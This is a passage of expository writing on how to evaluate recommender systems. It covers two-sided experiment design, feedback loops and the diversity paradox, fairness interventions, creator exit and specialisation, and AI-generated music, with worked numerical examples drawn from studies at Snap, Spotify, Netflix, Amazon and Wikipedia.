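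Separation, however, leaves each user with fewer items to choose from. In *The Price of Isolation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect at Snap, the company behind Snapchat. They gave every group the same recommender and varied only the share of creators available to it. With 10% of creators instead of 70%, viewing time for new and little-known content fell by 12.3%, and the number of stories watched to the end fell by 19.0%. In a smaller group, with 2% of viewers and 2% of creators, the declines were 29.8% and 41.8%. Effects on the whole feed were about a tenth as large, but these experiments are often meant to evaluate new content.

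One might expect the problem to disappear on a very large platform. Suppose a viewer sees the best match in the catalogue, and match quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of 99 items has an expected quality of 0.99, and the best of 9 has 0.90, a loss of 9%. Reducing 999 items to 99 costs only 0.9%. But if a few items suit a viewer exceptionally well, the loss may not shrink as the catalogue grows. For one family of such distributions, Shen and colleagues derive the approximate loss as

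$$L = 1 - p^{1/\alpha}$$

where $p$ is the share of the catalogue that remains and a lower $\alpha$ means that exceptional matches are more common. The formula does not include the size of the platform. With the $\alpha$ of 14.9 that they estimated for viewing time, a loss of no more than 5% requires each group to have at least 47% of the users and creators, which leaves room for only one experiment at a time. For completed stories, each group would need over 60%, which is impossible with two groups. Shen and colleagues can't tell from their data whether this distribution is the right one, and the formula underestimated the losses in the 2% group.

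Both groups in a two-sided test lose about equally, so the difference between them can still be informative, but it measures the new system's effect on a poorer platform. Gudmundsson and colleagues decided against the design at Pinterest partly for this reason and partly because dividing all its content across several products would have taken too many resources. For routine tests, Pinterest divides only users and counts positive reactions to little-seen content. Some benefit can still leak to the other group, but the engineers consider this minimal.

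### Clusters, separate data and the choice of side

A cluster design assigns each group of similar users, such as those in one country, to a single algorithm. Most of the people who influence one another's recommendations then use the same algorithm, and nobody loses access to content. Brennan and colleagues found that this works less well when users in different groups share tastes. They also simulated tests in which each algorithm learns only from its own users. Neither algorithm then benefits from data collected by the other, but each has less data to learn from, and the result can be biased if one group is larger or one algorithm needs more data. Language editions would be natural clusters for Wikipedia, but they differ greatly in size and content, and only a few are large.

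Another option is a switchback design, in which all users switch together between the old and new systems. This would suit a delivery service better than an encyclopedia, because an article improved under one system stays improved under the next.

*One-Sided Randomization in Two-Sided Platform Experiments* (Johari and Murthy, 2026) recommends randomizing the smaller side of the market if a platform can randomize only one. It studies markets in which each customer can book one listing and each listing can take one customer. When listings far outnumber customers, customers seldom compete for the same listing, so treating one customer hardly affects the others. A test on listings would have a larger sample, but most listings would receive no booking, so the result would not necessarily be more precise.

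Wulczyn and colleagues' system resembles such a market because it offered each missing article to only one editor and had far more articles than editors. Under Johari and Murthy's reasoning, randomising the editors would be the better choice for counting accepted suggestions. Their reasoning applies less directly to music or video, where any number of people can play the same item at once.

To measure changes in the encyclopedia itself, Wikipedia would still need to randomise articles, as Wulczyn and colleagues did. SuggestBot could permanently exclude a random tenth of the articles in every topic and compare their progress with that of the rest. It would then have to reject about 510 candidates per ordinary suggestion instead of 461, which would reduce relevance much less than the gender filter did. Editors could still find the excluded articles on their own. If they began to work on those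 articles less than before, that would be a sign that the suggestions were diverting their effort.

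## Effects over time on what people consume and creators make

A live test usually lasts weeks or months, but a recommender system may run for years. People choose from what it recommends, and their choices become the data for its next recommendations, a cycle researchers call a feedback loop. This loop can lead to the diversity paradox, in which each person consumes a wider range of things while everyone's combined consumption becomes narrower.

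Suppose four listeners each play ten songs a week, and each plays only their own favourite artist. A recommender then introduces all four to the same pop star, who gets half of everyone's plays. Every listener now hears two artists instead of one. But the star has 20 of the 40 plays and the four favourites have only five each, so the Gini coefficient across the five artists rises from 0.2 to 0.3.

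### How early sales shape later ones

Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, studied the loop with a very simple model. Customers arrive one at a time, and each buys one of two products, white or black. Left alone, a customer would buy white with probability $p$. The system recommends whichever product has sold more so far, or picks one at random if sales are equal. Each customer follows the recommendation with probability $r$ and otherwise keeps their own choice. If $X$ is white's share of past sales, the probability that the next customer buys white is

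$$f(X)=\begin{cases}p(1-r) & \text{if } X<\tfrac12\\[2pt] p(1-r)+\tfrac{r}{2} & \text{if } X=\tfrac12\\[2pt] p(1-r)+r & \text{if } X>\tfrac12\end{cases}$$

The sales record starts with one sale of each product. With $p=0.7$ and $r=0.5$, one possible run begins like this:

| Customer | Sales so far (white, black) | Recommendation | Chance of buying white | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | Random | 0.60 | Black |
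| 2 | 1, 2 | Black | 0.35 | Black |
| 3 | 1, 3 | Black | 0.35 | White |
| 4 | 2, 3 | Black | 0.35 | Black |

After four customers, black has two-thirds of the sales, although 70% of customers would have chosen white on their own. White could still recover, but every further sale of black makes that less likely.

In the long run, this market settles into one of two states. If white stays ahead, it gets 35% of sales from customers who ignore the recommendation and another 50% from those who follow it, for a total of 85%. If black stays ahead, white gets only the 35%. Fleder and Hosanagar show that white ends up ahead about 73% of the time. On average, the leading product ends up with about 80% of sales, compared with 70% without recommendations.

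A less popular product can't always win. With $p=0.9$ and $r=0.25$, white would get 67.5% of sales even while the system recommended black, so it would soon regain the lead and settle at about 93%. With $p=0.55$ and $r=0.75$, early luck matters much more. White ends up with either 89% or 14% of sales, and nobody can tell in advance which. For most values of $p$ and $r$, the recommender makes sales more concentrated.

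### When people explore the same things

The two-product model describes a single group of similar customers, so it can't show individual and collective diversity diverging. Fleder and Hosanagar therefore also simulated 50 consumers and 50 products on a two-dimensional map of tastes. Consumers prefer products close to them on the map, but at first they know about only some of them, mostly mainstream products near the centre and a few near their own position. A recommendation makes a consumer permanently aware of a product and more likely to buy it on that occasion.

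They tested two versions of collaborative filtering. The standard version recommends whatever has sold best among similar consumers. The adjusted version divides those sales by the product's total sales, because retailers see little point in recommending something that everyone already knows. These are the averages over 1,000 runs:

| | No recommendations | Standard version | Adjusted version |
|---|---|---|---|
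| Gini coefficient of sales | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Products a consumer knows about | 5.98 | 6.33 | 6.79 |
| Different products a consumer buys | 1.67 | 1.47 | 1.83 |

The adjusted version produces the paradox. The average consumer buys about 10% more distinct products, yet total sales become slightly more concentrated, because people discover products that others have already bought. The standard version makes consumers aware of more products but leads them to buy a narrower range. Neither version can recommend a product that has never sold, even if it would suit someone well.

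The paradox does not always occur, even in this model. Sales became less concentrated in 17% of the runs with the adjusted version. They also became slightly less concentrated on average when recommendations only informed consumers about products and did not otherwise promote them. A strong desire for variety had the same effect, because consumers then ignored popular suggestions and accepted unusual ones.

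### Early evidence from real customers

*Will the Global Village Fracture Into Tribes?* (Hosanagar, Fleder and colleagues, 2014) looked for these effects among users of a music recommendation service. It compared how their purchases changed after they began to receive recommendations with how purchases changed over the same period among people who received none. Users widened their interests and came to have more purchases in common with each other. The study was observational, so other differences between the two groups may explain some of these changes.

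The overlap grew partly because people bought more. If two people each pick five albums at random from the same 100, they will have 0.25 albums in common on average, compared with one if they each pick ten. But Hosanagar and colleagues found that users also bought a more similar mix of music, even after allowing for how much they bought.

In 2019 Dokyun Lee and Kartik Hosanagar published a randomised experiment at a large North American retailer, with more than a million users and about 82,000 products. Collaborative filtering made total sales less diverse than having no recommendations, while the diversity of individual purchases could still rise. Niche products sold more but lost market share, because popular products gained even more. If a niche product goes from 10 sales to 12 while a hit goes from 100 to 150, the niche product's share of the two falls from 9.1% to 7.4%. Its maker might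 be quite happy with the extra sales, even though the product would do worse on a measure of how sales are divided among products.

A Spotify experiment by David Holtz and colleagues, published in 2020, found the reverse pattern. Some users received podcast recommendations based on the music they listened to, and others received podcasts that were popular in their demographic group. Personalisation increased podcast streams by about 29%. The average person's podcasts became about 11.5% less diverse, but the podcasts of all users together became about 6% more diverse, as listeners became less like one another.

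### Simulating two years of purchases

Experiments like these are rare, and platforms seldom keep one running for years, so most research on feedback loops uses simulations. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, started from the real Amazon purchases of 2,191 people, sorted into 1,561 product categories such as vitamins. Their loop works as follows:

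1. The program trains a recommender on the first months of real purchases.
2. On each simulated day, the people who really bought something that day make the same number of purchases.
3. For each purchase, a person chooses from the recommender's top 20 with probability $\eta$, called the adoption rate. Otherwise they choose from a set made up of generally popular items (40%), their own past favourites (40%) and items new to them (20%).
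4. At the end of each month, the program retrains the recommender with the new purchases included.

The simulation runs for 24 months. The adoption rate ranges from 0, where nobody uses the recommender, to 1, where every purchase comes from its list. The simulation keeps the number of purchases the same as in real life, so people can't become more alike just by buying more, as they could in the music study.

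The results depended heavily on the algorithm. The table compares full adoption with no adoption for the two most different ones, LightGCN, which uses the network of links between users and items, and NeuMF, another neural method:

| | LightGCN | NeuMF |
|---|---|---|
| nDCG in the initial test | 0.197 | 0.281 |
| Average Gini coefficient of one person's purchases | −11% | −35% |
| Collective diversity | −28% | Almost unchanged |
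| Overlap between people's purchases | +110% | −33% |

Judging by the lower Gini coefficients, both algorithms made individuals' purchases more diverse, but only LightGCN greatly reduced collective diversity. At full adoption, it recommended only the 20 most popular categories. NeuMF was more accurate than LightGCN, so in this case the platform would not have had to give up accuracy to preserve collective diversity. The recommenders had little effect on individual diversity among the 10% of people who bought least, probably because the algorithms knew too little about them.

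### Whether the individual gain lasts

The same researchers extended the simulation in February 2026. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* covers eight algorithms and two datasets, with 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 listeners on the music site Last.fm. These are the effects of raising the adoption rate, measured at the end of the two years:

| | Amazon | Last.fm |
|---|---|---|
| Individual diversity | Small changes, mostly gains at full adoption | Clear gains for every algorithm |
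| Collective diversity | Falls for most algorithms | Small changes, often lowest at medium adoption |
| Overlap between users | More than doubles for SpectralCF, BPR and DCN-V2 | Rises by 15% at most |

On the Amazon data, SpectralCF, which uses patterns across the whole network of users and items, raised the collective Gini coefficient from 0.71 to 0.95. In one example, when the adoption rate rose from 0.2 to 0.8, coffee purchases rose 36% and electrical outlet purchases fell 86%. ItemKNN, a much simpler method that recommends items similar to a person's past choices, also sent some purchases to niche items. On Last.fm, ItemKNN produced the largest gains in individual diversity and the most diverse collective listening.

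An algorithm's effect also depends on the simulation's setup. In the 2025 simulation, SpectralCF and BPR made Amazon customers only moderately more alike. In the 2026 version, which used fewer customers and different training periods, they had two of the three strongest effects. A platform would therefore need to run a simulation with its own data and retraining schedule before choosing an algorithm based on this effect.

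The 2026 simulation also measured diversity each month. Individual diversity fell steadily over the two years at every adoption rate. People who relied heavily on the recommender started with more diverse consumption, but it narrowed at about the same pace as everyone else's. The researchers conclude that the individual gain is illusory.

That conclusion seems too strong. Consumption also narrowed at an adoption rate of zero, when nobody used the recommender, so the recommender can't be the only cause. Measuring its effect requires comparing people with and without it at the same date. On Last.fm, people who relied more on the recommender still had more diverse listening after two years. The simulation does show that consumption can be more diverse with a recommender than without one and still narrow from year to year.

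Some of the decline may also come from how the researchers measure diversity. Each person's Gini coefficient covers their whole history but leaves out anything they have never consumed. Suppose half of a shopper's purchases are coffee and the rest are divided equally among five other items. If the first two purchases are coffee and tea, the coefficient is 0. After ten purchases, five of coffee and one of each other item, it is 0.33, although the shopper's habits have not changed. Someone who buys only coffee always scores 0, the same as someone who never buys the same thing twice.

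A lower Gini coefficient can also reflect more even listening to the same artists. On Last.fm, SpectralCF lowered individual coefficients but brought artists almost no new listeners. An evaluator would learn more by also counting how many new items each person tries.

The simulated people also have no brand loyalty and ignore price. Barlacchi and colleagues acknowledge this and say the simulation needs checking against long-term data from real platforms.

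### Why the baseline decides the verdict

Netflix is the main recent example of evidence that points the other way. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, analysed the viewing of about two million American subscribers over 35 days, with a catalogue of about 7,000 titles. Their model estimates how much each person would like each title anyway, and adds a bonus when the title appears in that person's recommendations. They then used the model to predict what people would watch if Netflix replaced its system with a simpler one:

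| Replacement | Engagement | Gini coefficient | Herfindahl–Hirschman index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −0.7% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | −0.1% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +1.1% | +37.5% |

Engagement here means the probability that a subscriber watches anything on a given day. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index is the sum of the squared shares of viewing. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally popular titles that would produce the same concentration, so a 42.5% increase in the index reduces that number by about 30%. On this measure, the current system spreads viewing much more widely than a list of popular titles or the kind of method Netflix used a decade earlier.

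The Gini coefficient hardly changes because it depends on the whole catalogue, whereas the index depends mostly on the biggest hits. Suppose ten titles in a catalogue of 1,000 each get 5% of all viewing, and the other 990 share the rest equally. If one of the ten rises to 14% and the other nine fall to 4% each, the index rises by about 36%, but the Gini coefficient rises only from 0.490 to 0.491. The claim that personalisation greatly improves diversity at Netflix therefore concerns competition among the most watched titles, and we can infer little from it about the thousands with small audiences.

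Compared with random recommendations, the current system makes viewing slightly more concentrated, which fits a pattern in earlier research. In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation, a list of the five best-selling products produced a Gini coefficient of 0.85, higher than either version of collaborative filtering. Personalised recommendations would make a shop's sales more diverse if they replaced such a list, but less diverse if the shop had previously recommended nothing.

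| Evidence | Personalised recommendations compared with | Effect on collective diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Fleder and Hosanagar, simulation | No recommendations | Lower |
| Fleder and Hosanagar, simulation | A best-seller list | Higher |
| Lee and Hosanagar, retail experiment | No recommendations | Lower |
| Holtz and colleagues, Spotify experiment | Podcasts popular in a demographic group | Higher |
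| Zielnicki and colleagues, Netflix model | Random titles | Slightly lower |
| Zielnicki and colleagues, Netflix model | The most popular titles | Higher |

The right baseline depends on the decision. A streaming service has to put something on its home page, so a list of popular titles is a realistic alternative. For a shop considering its first recommender, the baseline is having none. For a community with a target composition, the main comparison is between the target and what people consume or edit, and even a system that is much better than a best-seller list can be far from that target.

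The Netflix figures also have limits. They are predictions from a model, which Zielnicki and colleagues compared with an experiment that changed which categories of titles people saw. The model's predictions of how viewing would shift between titles correlated well with the experimental results (0.86). The matrix factorisation system was basic and untuned, so a well-tuned one might lose less engagement. Five of the six researchers worked for Netflix and held a financial stake in it, and the sixth was a paid contractor. The study does not measure how diverse each person's viewing is, so it can't confirm or refute the full paradox, and it does not follow the feedback loop over years.

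### Whether fairness interventions last

A correction that works on the first day might stop working later if recommendations gradually concentrate consumption. *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, 2026) tests this with a 50-round simulation. In each round, every user picks one of 30 recommended items at random and usually gives it a good rating. The program then adds the new ratings to the data and retrains the recommender.

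Almost all the algorithms lowered aggregate diversity over time, and popular items became increasingly dominant. On data from the product review site Epinions, about 8,500 users added one rating each per round to a catalogue of about 8,500 items. The average popularity of the recommended items rose much faster than the roughly one rating per round expected from random recommendations.

Holzleitner and colleagues added two re-ranking corrections, xQuAD and calibration. xQuAD promotes items outside the group of popular ones that account for 80% of all interactions. Calibration adjusts recommendations toward the mixture of popular and obscure items in each user's history. A weight between 0 and 1 controls how strongly each correction applies.

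On a large set of MovieLens film ratings, the corrections kept reducing popularity bias throughout the 50 rounds, but only weights of 0.6 or 0.8 had a notable effect. On Epinions, where each user had rated a much smaller part of the catalogue, even these high weights sometimes had little effect. Results also depended on the underlying algorithm. The fairest on both datasets came from combining xQuAD with MultiVAE, which recommended many obscure items even before correction.

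The program reapplied the corrections in every round, so the results show that a correction can keep working while it is in use, but not that its benefits would last if a platform switched it off. The simulated users were also as likely to pick an obscure item as a famous one. Real users might skip the obscure items, which would then gain fewer ratings and remain hard to recommend. On Wikipedia, for example, the SuggestBot experiment raised women's share of suggested biographies by more than it raised their share of edited ones.

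### When the best match drives a creator away

All the simulations above have a fixed catalogue. In reality, musicians, film-makers and writers may stop working if too few people find their work, and others may change what they make to get recommended. The effects can differ between creators. Zielnicki and colleagues found that accurate targeting helps moderately popular titles most. The biggest hits appeal to almost everyone anyway, and the most obscure titles may be too niche to target well.

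Suppose a music service has 100 listeners and two musicians, Ana and Ben, and each musician needs at least 30 listeners to continue. Eighty listeners get a value of 1 from Ana's music and 0.9 from Ben's. The other 20 get 1 from Ben's and only 0.1 from Ana's. The service can send everyone to their best match, or it can send ten of Ana's listeners to Ben:

| | Best match for everyone | Ten listeners moved to Ben |
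|---|---|---|
| Audience in the first month | Ana 80, Ben 20 | Ana 70, Ben 30 |
| Total value in the first month | 100 | 99 |
| Audience in later months | Ana 100, Ben gives up | Ana 70, Ben 30 |
| Total value in each later month | 82 | 99 |

The best-match policy is slightly better in the first month and much worse in every later month, so a one-month test would favour it. Moving ten listeners reduces the total value by only 1 per month, and it keeps a musician whose loss would reduce the total by 18. The service could spread this small loss among Ana's 80 listeners by moving a different ten each month, so each would hear Ben one month in eight.

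In *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (2020), Martin Mladenov and colleagues model creators who leave if they don't get enough engagement. In this model, always choosing the best match for each user performs poorly in the long run. They instead match users and creators jointly, so that the creators who remain provide the highest total value over time. This resembles the joint methods for meeting a minimum exposure, except that the system also has to work out which creators are worth keeping.

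Keeping every creator is not always best. If only two listeners strongly preferred Ben, the service could keep him only by moving 28 others to him, which would lower their combined satisfaction by 2.8 per month. The two who preferred him would gain a combined 1.8, so total satisfaction would fall by 1. A community might still want to keep Ben for other reasons, such as preserving a regional style of music, but that decision would rest on a judgement about the target composition rather than on this calculation.

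The real threshold is also hard to know. Some musicians earn most of their money from concerts, and others would continue without any audience. Old songs usually stay in the catalogue after a musician stops recording, so listeners would lose only Ben's future work. A service could start by tracking how many creators in each group stop publishing, and whether more of them stop when their exposure falls.

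### When creators specialise and when they converge

Creators can also respond by changing their work. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Meena Jagadeesan, Nikhil Garg and Jacob Steinhardt, 2022) models this response. In the model, creators choose the type and quality of their content, and the system shows each user the content that suits them best. Creators try to reach as many users as possible while keeping production costs low.

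Suppose half the audience cares only about jazz and half only about folk. The cost of making music with jazz quality $x$ and folk quality $y$ is

$$c(x,y) = (x^2+y^2)^{\beta/2}$$

where a higher $\beta$ means that the cost rises more steeply with quality. A generalist who offers quality 1 to both groups pays $2^{\beta/2}$. Two specialists who each offer quality 1 to one group pay 1 each, or 2 in total.

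| $\beta$ | Cost of one generalist | Cost of two specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |

When $\beta$ is below 2, one generalist can serve both groups more cheaply, and creators can all settle on the same blend of jazz and folk. When it is above 2, trying to excel at both becomes too expensive, so different creators specialise. For two equally large groups whose tastes are not completely separate, the threshold is

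$$\beta^* = \frac{2}{1-\cos\theta}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two tastes, drawn as arrows. At 90 degrees the tastes have nothing in common and the threshold is 2. At 60 degrees it is 4. The more similar the groups are, the more steeply costs must rise before creators specialise.

Personalised recommendations can therefore lead to either a varied catalogue or a uniform one. Specialisation has a disadvantage for users too, because specialists compete less directly and can profit without improving their work as much. The model leaves out a lot, including creators' artistic preferences and their uncertainty about how the system ranks content. It is more useful for identifying what to measure than for predicting what a given platform's creators will do.

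### AI-generated content and volunteer editors

Generative AI changes these costs. If it made all music ten times cheaper to produce, creators in the model would still make the same choice between being generalists and specialists, because both would save 90%. AI could affect that choice only by changing how steeply cost rises with quality. If excellent work became hardly more expensive than average work, $\beta$ would fall and creators would have more reason to converge. Cheaper production could still bring in many more creators and make each one harder to find.

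The number of tracks creators upload is a poor measure of what people hear. In November 2025 the streaming service Deezer reported that it was receiving more than 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, about a third of all new tracks. It estimated that these tracks attracted only about 0.5% of streams, and it excluded them from its algorithmic recommendations. An evaluator who looked only at new tracks would greatly overestimate how far listening had shifted to AI-generated music. Stream counts alone, however, might not show how much harder it had become for a new musician to stand out.

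On Wikipedia, the people who receive SuggestBot's recommendations are also the creators. If a list suits the encyclopedia but bores an editor, Wikipedia could lose some of that editor's future work, much as the music service lost Ben's future songs because his audience was small.

SuggestBot also has a feedback loop, since an editor who accepts an article about a battle adds another battle to the history used for their next suggestions. Listeners can play the same hit indefinitely, but SuggestBot suggests only articles that need work, so its loop has a natural limit. As editors improve the articles on battles, fewer remain to suggest, and the system has to suggest articles on other subjects. The limit is weak in a subject with thousands of poor articles, where one editor could work for years without running out.
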